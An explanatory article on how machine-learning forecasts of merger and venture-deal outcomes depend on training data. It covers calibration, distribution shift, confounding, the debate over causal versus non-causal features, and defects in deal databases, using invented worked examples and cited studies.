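# How machine-learning predictions depend on training data, and why they can fail on new deals

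## What a model learns from past deals

Machine learning fits prediction rules to recorded examples. In supervised learning, its most common form, a program takes past cases and their outcomes and searches for a rule that would have predicted those outcomes well. People then apply this rule, or model, to cases whose outcomes are not yet known. Investors use such models for negotiated deals such as company acquisitions, venture investments and house purchases. How far they can trust the predictions depends mostly on how the old deals relate to the new one.

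In November 2013 the Irish drug maker Shire agreed to buy ViroPharma for 50 dollars a share, a deal that Karatas and Hirsa (2021) use as an illustration in *Predicting Status of Pre and Post M&A Deals*. ViroPharma's shares rose from 39.38 dollars before the announcement to 49.42 on the day. Someone who bought at 49.42 would gain 58 cents a share if the deal closed, and would lose about ten dollars if it collapsed and the price fell back to its old level. Ignoring interest, the purchase was profitable on average only if the chance of closing was above roughly 94.5%, a break-even figure that traders call the market-implied probability. Such a buyer needs a numerical estimate, because "it will probably close" is too vague to compare with that figure. The deal closed on 24 January 2014.

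A training record for a deal like this consists of features, the recorded facts that the model uses as input, and a label, the outcome it is supposed to predict. For *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026), Jajal, Mucha and colleagues assembled records of 1,648 large deals from 2022 to 2025. One of their models uses the market-implied probability and 26 other features, including the premium over the old share price, the deal's value, the share of the payment in cash, the size of any termination fee and whether the bid was hostile (opposed by the target's management). Their label records whether the deal closed as announced, was displaced by a higher bid, or collapsed with no higher bid. A simpler label is enough here: 1 if the deal closed and 0 if it did not.

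A model's features must use only information available on the forecast date, while the label records a later outcome. Jajal and colleagues fix several forecast dates for each deal and admit only documents released before each date. Karatas and Hirsa are less strict, and their inputs include the target's share price a week after the announcement and, in some versions, a daily sentiment score for the company that runs until 31 days after it. A model with those inputs could help somebody who decides in the fifth week, but it could not be used on announcement day. If a deal fell apart in its third week, the sentiment scores would also already reflect the collapse that the model is meant to predict. This is leakage, the use of information that would not have been available when the prediction was needed.

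### Choosing the rule with the smallest average error

Training starts from a family of candidate rules and a penalty for being wrong, which the field calls a loss. Write $x_i$ for the features of past deal number $i$, $y_i$ for its label, and $f(x_i)$ for the prediction that rule $f$ gives. With $n$ past deals, the average loss is

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big)$$

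and training means finding the $f$ that makes this as small as possible. What anyone really wants is a small average loss over future deals. As *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) explains, nobody can compute that quantity, because nobody knows the distribution the deals come from, so the average over the records has to stand in for it.

The usual penalty for a numerical prediction is the squared error, $(y - f(x))^2$. Suppose that a share $a$ of a group of similar past deals closed, and that the rule gives every deal in the group the same prediction $q$. The average loss in the group is

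$$a(1-q)^2 + (1-a)q^2 = (q-a)^2 + a(1-a)$$

The last term does not depend on $q$, so the sum is smallest when $q = a$, which makes the first term zero. The best prediction is therefore the average outcome among similar past deals. For a label of 0 or 1, that average is the fraction that closed. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, give the general result, which holds for any distribution of features and outcomes. They also show that cross-entropy, a logarithmic penalty more common for yes-or-no outcomes, leads to the same answer.

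An invented set of 1,000 past deals makes this concrete.

| | Closed | Failed | Total | Share that closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile bids | 40 | 60 | 100 | 0.40 |
| All other bids | 800 | 100 | 900 | 0.89 |
| All deals | 840 | 160 | 1,000 | 0.84 |

If hostility is the only feature, the trained model consists of two numbers, 0.40 for a hostile bid and about 0.89 for any other. These figures are made up, but the direction is realistic. In the earlier studies that Karatas and Hirsa review, the attitude of the target's management is repeatedly among the strongest predictors.

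The calculation doesn't include the reason hostile bids fail. Boards may put up legal defences, or hostile bidders may tend to offer too little, but the fraction is 0.40 either way. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, trace this style of prediction back to the astronomer Edmund Halley, who in 1693 used records of births and deaths in Breslau to work out a fair price for life annuities. As they put it, "prediction requires no physics", and Halley worked out the price without a theory of mortality.

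### How different models store the pattern

Counting is enough with one feature but not with many, because twenty yes-or-no features make more than a million combinations, and almost all of them will match no deal in any set of records. A model therefore has to pool information across deals that are only partly alike. The main types of model differ in how they do this.

Logistic regression keeps one weight per feature. It adds up the weights that apply to a deal and converts the total into a probability. In the invented example, it would store a starting value of 2.08, which corresponds to odds of 8 to 1 in favour of closing, and a weight of −2.48 for hostility, which divides those odds by twelve. The weight is the same for every hostile bid, whether the bidder pays in cash or in shares, unless the modeller adds a separate feature for the combination of hostility and payment method.

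Gradient-boosted trees can pick up such combinations unaided. A decision tree is a short series of questions (is the bid hostile? is there a financing condition?) that ends in a number. The training procedure builds one small tree, then another to reduce the errors that remain, and so on. The prediction comes from the sum of all the trees. Jajal and colleagues use XGBoost, a standard program of this kind, with 50 trees and at most five questions in a row. The trained model stores the questions, their cut-off points and a number at the end of each path, so a hostile cash bid and a hostile share bid can get quite different predictions.

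A fine-tuned language model stores the pattern in a form that is much harder to read. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a narrower set of examples. Jajal and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, on files about past deals, each paired with a model report and a set of probabilities. These target probabilities blend the real outcome with the market's view at the time, because training only on outcomes, coded as zeros and ones, encourages overconfidence while a deal is still far from resolution. Training adjusts the network's internal weights to make the desired text more likely. The same weights also store everything else the model has learned about language, so an analyst cannot look up an entry for "hostile" and can only change the input and watch the output. When Jajal and colleagues did this for one deal, adding opposition from a major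 shareholder lowered the forecast from 82% to 54%, while adding rumours of financing trouble changed it by one percentage point.

### From old deals to new ones

The arithmetic so far covers only past deals. Applying the 0.40 to next year's hostile bid requires assuming that the training cases and the new cases are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning*, makes this assumption part of the definition of the learning problem. For deals, it means that the mix of bids stays the same, bids with the same features keep the same chance of closing, and the outcome of one deal carries no information about the luck of another.

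Real records do not fully meet the independence assumption, even when conditions stay the same. Jajal and colleagues have 4,155 forecasts but only 1,648 deals. Forecasts about the same deal share one outcome, so the number of forecasts overstates the evidence. Seldin warns that with dependent data, the average error on the records may approach the true error more slowly than the theory predicts, or not at all. Jajal and colleagues regard merger outcomes as largely idiosyncratic from deal to deal. That seems reasonable for ordinary years, but less so for a year in which lenders withdraw from many buyers at once.

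If the assumption does hold, the modeller can estimate how good a model is by setting aside, say, 200 of the 1,000 deals, training on the other 800 and measuring the loss on the 200. Seldin explains that this test is fair because replacing a held-out deal with a new one from the same distribution would not change the trained model, so on average the two deals give the same loss. The estimate is unbiased but noisy. About 20 of the 200 held-out deals would be hostile, and with so few, 30% or 50% of them could easily close when the true chance is 40%.

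Held-out deals are good at exposing overfitting, which happens when a rule fits accidents of the training records and so does worse on new cases from the same distribution. In the extreme case, a model copies the outcome of the single most similar past deal. It makes no errors on its training records, because every deal is most similar to itself, but this perfect score doesn't measure how well it predicts new deals. Milder overfitting is common. If three of the hostile bids happened to come from shipping companies and all three closed, a flexible model may learn to predict that hostile bids by shipping companies succeed.

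Seldin compares the problem to choosing an archer on the strength of one trial shot each: with enough poor archers in the line, one of them will hit the bullseye. He also gives a limit on how bad it can get. For $M$ candidate rules, each scored on the same $n$ independent cases by its rate of wrong answers, the probability that at least one has a true error rate exceeding its measured rate by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most

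$$M e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

With 1,000 rules, 200 deals and a gap of ten percentage points, the formula gives an upper limit of about 18, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. With 1,000 deals, the limit falls to about two in a million. More data therefore greatly reduces the risk of overfitting, provided that the number of candidate rules does not grow even faster.

More data of the same kind does not fix distribution shift, which Duarte and colleagues define as a discrepancy between the distribution of the training data and that of the data on which the model will be used. Suppose a change in the law gives boards stronger defences, and the share of hostile bids that close falls from 40% to 25%. The held-out deals come from the old records, where the rate is still 40%, so the model passes its test and then fails in use. Ten times as many old records would only give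 a more precise estimate of the old rate. The guarantee in the formula also no longer holds, because it assumes that the new deals come from the same distribution as the deals used to compute the scores.

### Measuring how good the predictions are

The base rate is the share of all cases in which the outcome occurs. It is 0.84 in the invented example, and Jajal and colleagues found almost the same figure in their real deals. In Karatas and Hirsa's set of 17,440 deals going back to 2001, 80.84% of those before 2019 closed, as did 79.89% of those from 2019 on. A base rate this high makes plain accuracy misleading. A rule that always predicts closing is right for 84% of the invented deals but never catches a failure. A rule that predicts failure for hostile bids and closing for the rest does catch some failures, yet its accuracy is only slightly higher, at 86%.

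Precision and recall show the difference. Both require choosing which outcome to detect, and Karatas and Hirsa choose cancellation, because mistaking a deal that will be cancelled for a safe one costs an investor more than the opposite mistake. Precision is the share of predicted cancellations that are correct. The hostile-bid rule predicts 100 cancellations and 60 of them are correct, so its precision is 0.60. Recall is the share of all actual cancellations that the rule predicts, here 60 out of 160, or 0.375.

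Recall and precision trade off against each other. On the deals from 2019 onward, Karatas and Hirsa's logistic regression had a recall of 71% and a precision of 57%. A neural network that they tuned for accuracy had a recall of 59% and a precision of 76%. Another, tuned for recall, caught 85% of the cancellations, but only a third of the deals it flagged were cancelled. Its overall accuracy was 62%, far below the accuracy of predicting that every deal will close. Which model is best depends on how much a missed cancellation costs compared with a false alarm.

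Precision also depends on the base rate, as a formula in Hardt and Recht shows. If 8% of deals failed instead of 16%, and the hostile-bid rule still caught 37.5% of the failures and wrongly flagged the same fraction of the deals that closed, its precision would fall from 0.60 to about 0.41.

Calibration matters more to anyone who needs a probability, as the buyer of ViroPharma shares did. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the deals to which it gives an 80% chance of closing do close. But a calibrated model may still be unable to tell a safe deal from a risky one. For example, a model that gives 84% to every deal is perfectly calibrated on the invented records.

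A common remedy for scarce failures can destroy calibration. Modellers often give failed deals extra weight in training, or add copies or synthetic examples of them, so that the rarer outcome has more influence on the model. Both merger studies do some version of this. Duarte and colleagues point out that the proportions in the training set then act as the model's assumed base rate. If failures and closings carry equal total weight in the invented example, the best prediction for a hostile bid drops from 0.40 to 0.11, and for other bids from 0.89 to 0.60. The new numbers still rank deals correctly by risk, but they don't give the chances of closing unless someone converts them back.

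The Brier score combines calibration and the ability to separate deals that close from deals that fail. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the deal closes and 0 if it fails, so lower is better. A forecast of 0.80 contributes 0.04 if the deal closes and 0.64 if it fails. Jajal and colleagues mostly report a class-balanced version, in which failed deals and successful ones each carry half the total weight. The two versions can rank the same forecasts differently, as they do on the invented deals.

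| Forecast of closing | Brier score | Class-balanced Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.84 for every deal | 0.134 | 0.366 |
| 0.50 for every deal | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 0.40 if hostile, 0.89 if not | 0.113 | 0.291 |
| 0.11 if hostile, 0.60 if not | 0.194 | 0.210 |

Forecasting the true frequencies gives the best plain score, but its class-balanced score is worse than even that of a 50% forecast for every deal. This is because class-balanced scoring favors predictions that would be right if half of all deals failed.

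## Why a useful correlation may not last

As the hostile-bid example showed, a model's predictions do not depend on why a feature was correlated with an outcome, and neither do the scores people use to judge the model. This does no harm as long as the reason for the correlation still holds.

Training rewards any feature that correlates with the outcome, but a correlation lasts only while the process behind it lasts, and the records alone often can't show which process that is. Accuracy on past deals therefore does not establish accuracy on new ones. This argument is roughly right, although each step needs some correction. There is much weaker evidence for the advice many researchers draw from it, which is to build models only on the causes of the outcome. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this advice on 16 prediction tasks and found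 none where it helped.

### An example with advisers

Suppose that easy deals close 95% of the time and hard ones 60%. A hard deal might be one between two competitors, which a regulator could block. Leading advisers are choosy, and 80% of their deals are easy, compared with 40% for other advisers. With 1,000 invented deals for each group, the outcomes would be:

| | Easy deals | Hard deals | Closed | Share that closed |
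|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading adviser | 800 | 200 | 880 | 0.88 |
| Other adviser | 400 | 600 | 740 | 0.74 |

The training records list each deal's adviser and outcome but not its difficulty. A model trained on them predicts an 88% chance of closing for a leading adviser's deal and 74% for any other, and its predictions are well calibrated on held-out deals from the same years. Yet in this example the advisers don't affect whether a deal closes, since an easy deal closes 95% of the time whoever advises on it.

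Now leading advisers begin to accept harder work, and only 40% of their deals are easy. Their closing rate falls to 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.60 = 0.74. The model still predicts 88%, because none of its inputs has changed. Prashant and Ribeiro (2024), in *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders*, write the general relation as an average over the unrecorded factor. With $x$ for the recorded features, $y$ for the outcome and $z$ for the difficulty, it is

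$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z P(z \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, z)$$

The model learns the left-hand side, $P(y \mid x)$. This probability changed because $P(z \mid x)$, the shares of easy and hard deals among those with a leading adviser, changed. The closing rates of easy and hard deals, $P(y \mid x, z)$, stayed the same. When the chance of the outcome changes for deals with the same recorded features, researchers call it concept shift.

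The model's forecasts can also be misleading while the correlation still holds. Suppose a company has a hard deal and an ordinary adviser, and the model predicts a 74% chance of closing. If the company hires a leading adviser, the forecast rises to 88%, but the real chance is 60% with either adviser. The 88% correctly reflects how often deals with leading advisers close, but it doesn't measure how switching advisers would affect this company's deal.

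A more careful analysis of the same records of advisers and outcomes could not have warned the company. The same 880 and 740 closings would occur if all deals were equally difficult and leading advisers raised any deal's chance of closing from 74% to 88%. Any calculation on advisers and outcomes would give the same result in both cases, but hiring a leading adviser would help only in the second. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* that no amount of data from the old setting can determine whether a set of features will keep its relation to the outcome in the new one. That requires outside knowledge of how the features and the outcome come about and of what has changed.

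Better records can help a lot, though. If somebody adds a column for difficulty, the adviser's advantage disappears among deals of equal difficulty, and a logistic regression with both features would give the adviser a weight of about zero. The weight a feature gets in training depends on what it adds to the other features, not just on its correlation with the outcome. But nobody records difficulty as a single field. An analyst has to work it out, and as Jajal and colleagues note, studying one deal can mean reading a hundred-page merger agreement and anticipating how regulators in several jurisdictions will respond.

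### Why a feature and an outcome go together

Some features are causes, which means that changing them would change the chance of the outcome. A clause that lets the buyer withdraw if it fails to raise the money is plausibly a cause, because removing it would give the deal one fewer way to fail.

Other features are proxies, which stand in for something the records lack. One example is the target's share price after the announcement. Traders who have read the filings sell when they see trouble, so the price reflects it, but buying shares to push the price up would not remove a regulator's objection. Models can rely heavily on such a proxy. For example, the XGBoost forecasts of Jajal and colleagues have a correlation of 0.75 with the market-implied probability.

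An association is confounded when a third factor influences both the feature and the outcome. In the example, deal difficulty affects both who takes the deal and whether it closes. The adviser's name is therefore also a proxy for difficulty, which is why it helps prediction. But because the association is confounded, hiring that adviser may do nothing to help a deal close.

A chance association has no process behind it, as with the three hostile bids by shipping companies that all happened to close. More records from the same period would probably reveal the coincidence, but they would not correct for confounding.

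A spurious correlation is an association that holds in the training data but disappears when the circumstances that produced it change. The adviser's 88% fits this definition. Many people use the term more loosely for any association that is not causal, which assumes that no such association will last. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues point out in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) that a non-causal relation can hold in every setting a study covers. Their example is predicting an illness from its symptoms, which are effects of the illness but still very good evidence of it.

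Causal relations can also hold in one place but not another. Nastl and Hardt mention research on class sizes, in which smaller classes seemed to improve teaching outcomes in Tennessee but did much less in California. The effect of a cause depends on its surroundings, which can also change. For a deal model, it is therefore useful to ask how likely a feature's relation to the outcome is to change, and knowing whether the feature is a cause only partly answers this.

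### Shortcuts and tied models

Concern about unreliable associations grew as neural networks spread, because it is hard to find out which features a network uses. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020) described the problem across several fields. A shortcut is a rule that gives right answers on the training data and on ordinary tests without using the features people intended. According to *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022), which summarises later research, networks tend to learn easy features when those are enough to classify the training images correctly. A network may use a picture's background or texture instead of the object in it, and then make different predictions for the same object in different places. An adviser's name is easy in the same sense, because it takes up one field while the evidence on a deal's difficulty is spread over hundreds of pages.

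In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) described a related problem. Training can produce several models that do equally well on held-out data but perform differently on stress tests, which use cases that deliberately differ from the records. They called this underspecification because the data do not specify which model to prefer.

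Suppose that in the records every deal with a leading adviser also had fully committed financing, and no other deal did. One model relies entirely on the adviser and another entirely on the financing. They make identical predictions for every past deal, including the held-out ones. Then a new deal arrives with a leading adviser and no committed financing. The first model gives it a probability of 88% and the second 74%. Which model an investor has may depend on something as minor as the random numbers from which training started. A larger held-out set from the same years would not distinguish the models. Testing both on a single made-up deal with the unusual combination would show that they disagree, but not which is right.

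Later work supports a milder version of the worry about shortcuts. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) trained many kinds of neural network on all the data up to a given date and tested them on later periods. One dataset holds 37,921 portraits of American high-school seniors from 1905 to 2013, in which hairstyles and clothing change from decade to decade. The others are Amazon reviews and the abstracts of scientific papers. The models that relied on small, highly informative details were the most accurate within their own period, but their accuracy then declined fastest, because those details were often the ones that changed most. Models that used general-purpose image or text encoders, trained beforehand on other data, started out less accurate and declined more slowly. A model that declines fastest may still stay ahead for years if its initial lead is large enough, and portraits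 and reviews are very different from merger records. Still, the result suggests that a high score on held-out deals can come partly from the features least likely to last.

### Searching for relations that stay the same

If some relations last and others don't, a modeller might try to separate them by looking at how they behaved in the past. This is the idea behind invariant risk minimization, which Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, proposed. Ordinary training pools all the records. Their method keeps them apart in environments, such as years or countries, and looks for a summary of the features for which one prediction rule is the best possible in every environment at once. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) states the condition formally. If $\Phi$ turns the features into a summary, $w$ turns the summary into a prediction and $R^e$ is the average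 loss in environment $e$, the condition is

$$w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \quad \text{for every } e$$

In the adviser example, suppose the table above describes one period, and in a second period both groups of advisers took 60% easy deals and so closed 81% of their deals. The best prediction for a leading adviser's deal is then 88% in the first period and 81% in the second, and no rule that distinguishes between the advisers can be the best in both. A rule that ignores the adviser and predicts 81% for every deal passes the method's test, because 1,200 of the 2,000 deals were easy in each period. The method would therefore drop the adviser, which is what someone who knew that difficulty explained the gap between advisers would want if the mix of deals was likely to change again. If the records included difficulty, the method would keep it, because easy deals closed at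 95% and hard ones at 60% in both periods.

This works only because the advisers' habits differed between the two periods. If the habits had changed only after the training years, the adviser would have passed the test and stayed in the model. According to *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), the main theorem in the original paper covers linear models and requires sufficiently diverse training environments. Kostin and colleagues construct a case in which two training environments differ in one feature and the new setting differs in three. Invariant risk minimization then produces the same model as ordinary training on all the features, and its error grows without limit as the shift gets larger.

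Invariant risk minimization has a poor record in practice. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added artificial spurious correlations to medical data and compared ordinary training with methods designed to transfer to new settings. Those methods did significantly better only when the added correlation was so extreme that the ordinary model relied on it completely and did worse than chance once it was reversed. Even then, they did much worse than an ordinary model trained on data without the added correlation. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) tested methods on eight tabular datasets and reports an average accuracy in new settings of 64.9% for invariant risk minimization and 77.0% for plain XGBoost. These averages are over randomly chosen configurations of each method, not tuned ones, which may exaggerate the difference.

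Kostin and colleagues give two reasons for results like these. The available environments usually don't reveal which features are stable, and even when they do, the stable features may predict the outcome badly.

### Whether prediction needs causes

There is also a case for using the adviser to predict whether a deal will close. Someone buying shares is not going to change the adviser, the price or anything else about the deal, and only wants to know how often deals like this one close. Like Halley with his annuities, this investor can use the 88% rate for leading advisers without knowing why it holds. As long as nothing changes, a model that uses the adviser predicts the true rate for both groups, while one that ignores the adviser predicts 81% for every deal, which is seven points too low for leading advisers and seven points too high for the others. By the formula for squared error in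 the previous section, the avoidable part of its error is the square of that seven-point gap.

On leading advisers' deals, a prediction of 88% is closer to the truth than one of 81% until the true rate falls below 84.5%, which happens when the share of easy deals among them drops from 80% to below 70%. A small change in the advisers' habits is therefore not a reason to drop the feature, but the fall to 40% easy deals is, because the 88% prediction is then 14 points too high and the 81% prediction only seven.

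Kostin and colleagues find the same pattern in an artificial problem modelled on diagnosing skin cancer. The outcome has two causes and two effects, each with random noise of standard deviation 1. In the new setting both causes and one of the effects shift by an amount $t$. A model that uses only the two causes has an average squared error of 1 however large the shift is. Adding the effect that did not shift reduces the error to 1/2, again for any shift. A model that uses all four features has an error of

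$$\frac{1}{3} + \frac{t^2}{9}$$

which is the lowest of the three until $t$ reaches about 1.2, and is still lower than that of the causes alone until about 2.4. For large shifts the best of these models includes an effect of the outcome, so even there the advice to use only causes would be wrong.

Nastl and Hardt tested the advice on real data. They took 16 yes-or-no prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with a built-in split between a training population and a different one. They used the research literature to sort each task's features. They counted a feature as causal only if it almost certainly affected the outcome and it was hard to argue that the outcome affected it. A wider "arguably causal" set added features that plausibly affected the outcome, or where the feature and the outcome might affect each other. In the task of predicting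 diabetes, for example, 4 of the 25 features were causal, including education and former smoking. The arguably causal set had 17, including obesity and diet, which diabetes can also influence. High blood pressure, a consequence of diabetes, was in neither set. Nastl and Hardt trained about 42,000 models, from gradient-boosted trees to recent neural networks.

Within the margin of error, the models with all the features were the most accurate in all 16 tasks, both on the original population and on the new one. The models with the arguably causal features came second, and those with only the strictly causal features came last. Moving to the new population also reduced accuracy significantly less for the models with all the features in seven tasks. The causal models lost less in only one task, where the model had learned to predict the more common outcome for everybody. Five tasks included features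 that were consequences of the outcome. These had no predictive value alone, but adding them to the causal features improved accuracy on the new population in all five tasks. Invariant risk minimization and four similar methods never beat ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features in the eight tasks where they could run. Algorithms that try to discover causes from data rarely returned any, and one of them listed the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment.

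Part of the gap surely arises because the causal models had fewer features to work with. Only 5 of the 7,491 features in the hospital mortality task were causal, and in seven of the 16 tasks the causal models did little more than predict the majority outcome. This doesn't weaken the result much, because a modeller who follows the advice to use only causal features also gives up the information in the others. A bigger limitation for this report is that none of the 16 tasks concerns deals. Nastl and Hardt say that they do not dispute the theory, only how often its assumptions hold in data like theirs.

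In a direct reply, Machlanski and colleagues examined three of the datasets in which causal features had done worst by comparison. They found that many features labeled causal were among those whose relation to the outcome changed most between populations, including place of birth and race in the income task. For many non-causal features, that relation hardly changed. The researchers argue that a true causal mechanism should stay the same across populations, so either the labels were wrong or unrecorded factors had interfered. They also ran a simulation in which the relation between the non-causal features and the outcome kept its strength but reversed direction in the test data. The model restricted to the causal feature performed best in that test.

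The reply is convincing as a diagnosis, but it supports the advice less well. A modeller has to select the causes beforehand, which is impossible if a feature stops counting as a cause once its relation to the outcome turns out to have changed. The simulation doesn't settle much either. Its formula adds the "non-causal" features into the outcome in the same way as the causal one, so it shows that features are harmful when their relation to the outcome reverses, which neither side had denied.

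Reddy and colleagues explain both sets of findings by proposing that unrecorded factors influence both the features and the outcome, and that these factors differ between populations. Even the relation between a real cause and the outcome can then appear to change. Extra features help because some of them are proxies for the unrecorded factors. In the adviser example, suppose the records also show whether the press expected a regulatory review, which it did for 80% of hard deals and 10% of easy ones. Press speculation does not block deals, but a model that uses it together with the adviser predicts 72% for a leading adviser's deal if the press expected a review and 93% if it did not. After the advisers change their habits, the true rates are 63% and 86%. The model is now wrong by nine and seven points, compared with 14 when it used the adviser alone. This improvement depends on the press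 still distinguishing hard deals from easy ones as well as it did before.

Their evidence that this happens in real data is indirect. They found every common type of distribution shift in all eight datasets. Hidden factors would produce this mixture, but so could other changes. Their accuracy figures also weaken the earlier result slightly. The strictly causal features did worst on new populations with all five methods, but with three of the five, the arguably causal features did a little better than the full set.

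In the same experiments, XGBoost models using all the features averaged 85.2% accuracy on held-out cases from the original populations and 77.0% on the new populations. With only the causal features, the averages were 81.2% and 69.9%. Held-out accuracy was therefore enough to pick the better model, but it was about eight points higher than that model's accuracy on the new populations. Picking the better model is not enough for a trader who has to compare a forecast with a break-even figure of 94.5%, because the level of the forecast also has to be right.

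## What is missing or wrong in records of past deals

Forecasts can be too high or too low overall even when nothing about deals has changed, because the records behind them may leave out some deals, describe others wrongly, or include too few of the kind that matters. The direction of the error depends on the defect, and simple arithmetic can correct one of the largest defects.

### Deals that never reach the training set

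Much merger research relies on SDC, a commercial database from Thomson Financial. In *Implications of Data Screens on Merger and Acquisition Analysis*, Netter, Stegemoller and Wintoki (2011) found 311,894 completed acquisitions in SDC for 1992 to 2009, after deleting 9,332 duplicates. They then applied the filters that merger studies commonly use.

| Deals that remain after each filter | Number |
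|---|---|
| All completed acquisitions of control | 311,894 |
| The buyer is American | 128,900 |
| The buyer's share prices are available | 67,265 |
| The target is at least 1% of the buyer's size | 28,412 |
| The target is also listed and worth at least $50 million | 3,100 |

The number in the last row is 1% of the number in the first. Undisclosed terms account for much of the loss, because nobody can compare the sizes of target and buyer without a price. Among the American buyers' deals, 73% are purchases of assets, and 65% of those have no recorded price. Another 21% are mergers, and 35% of those have no recorded price. So more than half of these deals lack a price. Netter and colleagues note that a deal without a price usually lacks the method of payment too.

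The deals that remain differ from those left out. When one large listed company buys another, the buyer's shares fall on average at the announcement, whereas they rise in the wider samples. A model of buyers' returns trained on the 3,100 deals would therefore predict returns that are too low for a small purchase of a private company.

SDC also misses some deals altogether. It had 68 of the 71 acquisitions that the technology company Cisco made between 1995 and 2004, but its coverage of earlier years is much worse. For 1980 and 1981 it has less than a third as many American deals as a rival count by W. T. Grimm & Co., while for 1991 it has 1.84 times as many. If a model used the number of recent deals in SDC as a feature, part of the apparent boom in the 1980s would come from better record-keeping.

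Tanna, Yousef and Nnadi (2020) point out in *Probability of Mergers and Acquisitions Deal Failure* that many studies keep only completed deals. A model can't learn to predict whether deals will close from such a sample, because every label is 1 and the best prediction is 100% for every deal. The sample can also distort other predictions. If low offers fail more often, a model that learns the usual premium from completed deals will overestimate it. Tanna and colleagues included failed deals in their sample of 46,758 bids by listed companies between 1977 and 2012, of which 10,269 (22%) were cancelled.

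They also found that bids for listed targets fail more often than bids for private ones. On that evidence, a model trained on listed targets would underestimate a private deal's chance of closing. But some of the difference may come from how deals enter the database. Thomson Financial's *Sample File* (2008) includes SDC's entry for Krispy Kreme's purchase of Digital Java, a coffee company. The terms are undisclosed, and the announcement and completion are both dated 22 February 2001. If the talks had collapsed before then, there would probably be no entry. When private deals become public only on completion, their recorded closing rate is too high.

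Records for listed companies have the same problem, because they also begin with an announcement. Suppose 1,000 buyers each approach a company, 500 of them announce a deal, and 420 of those deals close. The closing rate in the records is 84%. That is the right figure for a trader who buys shares after the announcement, but for a board that has just received an approach, the chance of a deal closing is 42%. A database of announced deals leaves out the other 500 approaches, and I know of no reliable count of how many approaches end without an announcement.

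### Blank, overwritten and mistaken entries

The record of a deal in the training set may include information from after its announcement. *Securities Data Company and Zephyr, Data Sources for M&A Research* (Delanghe, 2015) found that Zephyr, a competitor of SDC, continuously overwrites its data on companies. An old deal may therefore appear with the buyer's size after the purchase. This leakage makes a model look better in tests than it will be in use. It could easily happen with the Krispy Kreme entry, which is a printout from March 2008, seven years after the deal, and doesn't show which fields were already filled in on the day of the announcement.

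Announcement dates can be wrong too. Barnes, Harp and Oler (2014), in *Evaluating the SDC Mergers and Acquisitions Database*, cite an earlier check of 500 randomly chosen acquisitions that found an error rate of 7.4% in SDC's announcement dates. Academics use this date field heavily, as Mulherin and Simsir note in *Measuring Deal Premiums in Takeovers*. An error of a single day can ruin a feature such as the deal premium. Shire paid 50 dollars a share for ViroPharma, a premium of 27% over the pre-announcement price of 39.38 dollars. If the recorded date were one day late, the premium would be calculated from a price of 49.42 dollars and would be only 1.2%.

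When Barnes and colleagues compared 20 years of SDC entries with data they had collected by hand, they found more errors for smaller buyers and for those whose shares were cheap relative to their book value. Evenly spread errors would mostly weaken the link between the premium and the outcome, but this uneven pattern can also create bias. Preliminary tests in the same study suggest that the bias is small overall, though it could matter to someone who studies only these kinds of buyers.

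Blank fields are hard to interpret. For *VCBench*, Chen, Ternasky and colleagues (2025) assembled 9,000 profiles of startup founders to test how well language models predict success. They point out that an empty field for earlier company sales may mean that the founder never sold a company or that nobody recorded the sale. They filled some gaps by checking one source against another, but that works only if one of the sources contains the missing information.

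Suppose that 100 founders have sold a company before and 30 of them succeed again, while 54 (6%) of the 900 other founders succeed. If half of the earlier sales are missing at random and the model treats each blank as "no sale", the founders with a recorded sale still succeed 30% of the time. The rate for everyone else rises to 7.3%, because that group now includes some experienced founders. If people instead complete the profiles of successful founders and neglect the rest, so that all 30 successes but only 35 of the 70 failures have the earlier sale on record, the success rate after a sale appears to be 46%. The model's prediction for a new founder with a recorded sale is then far too high.

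Many modellers replace missing values with estimates, a step called imputation. Beckenstrater did this in *Predicting mergers and acquisitions using machine learning* (2023) because some of the algorithms could not run on incomplete data. An estimate based on typical companies makes an unusual company look ordinary. It also can't recover a fact that was missing for a reason connected with the outcome.

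Wrong labels do the most harm to forecasts near 0% or 100%. If a share $e$ of labels is wrong at random, a group of deals with a true closing rate $a$ appears to close at the rate

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

If 5% of labels are wrong, the apparent completion rate in the invented table rises from 40% to 41% for hostile bids and falls from 89% to 85% for the others. A very safe group that closes 98% of the time appears to close 93.2% of the time. A trader who needs a 94.5% chance of completion to break even would turn down these deals, although they are profitable on average. If the compilers instead make errors in only one direction, by missing some cancellations and leaving those deals marked as completed, every forecast is too high.

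### Outcomes that nobody sees

An investor's own records show what happened to the companies the investor funded, but not what would have happened to the others if they had received the same money. Careful record-keeping can't fill this gap. Researchers call this the selective labels problem because a past decision determined which cases have a label.

Suppose an investor funds all 200 founders it meets who have started companies before, and 40 succeed. The investor also meets 800 first-time founders but funds only the 80 who gave an impressive demonstration, and 16 succeed. Both funded groups succeed 20% of the time, so a model trained on these records learns that experience makes no difference. If 24 of the 720 rejected founders would also have succeeded, the true rate for first-time founders is 40 out of 800, or 5%. The model would therefore overstate first-time founders' chances fourfold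 if it were used to screen all applicants. A test on held-out deals would not reveal this error, because those deals also include only founders the investor chose to fund.

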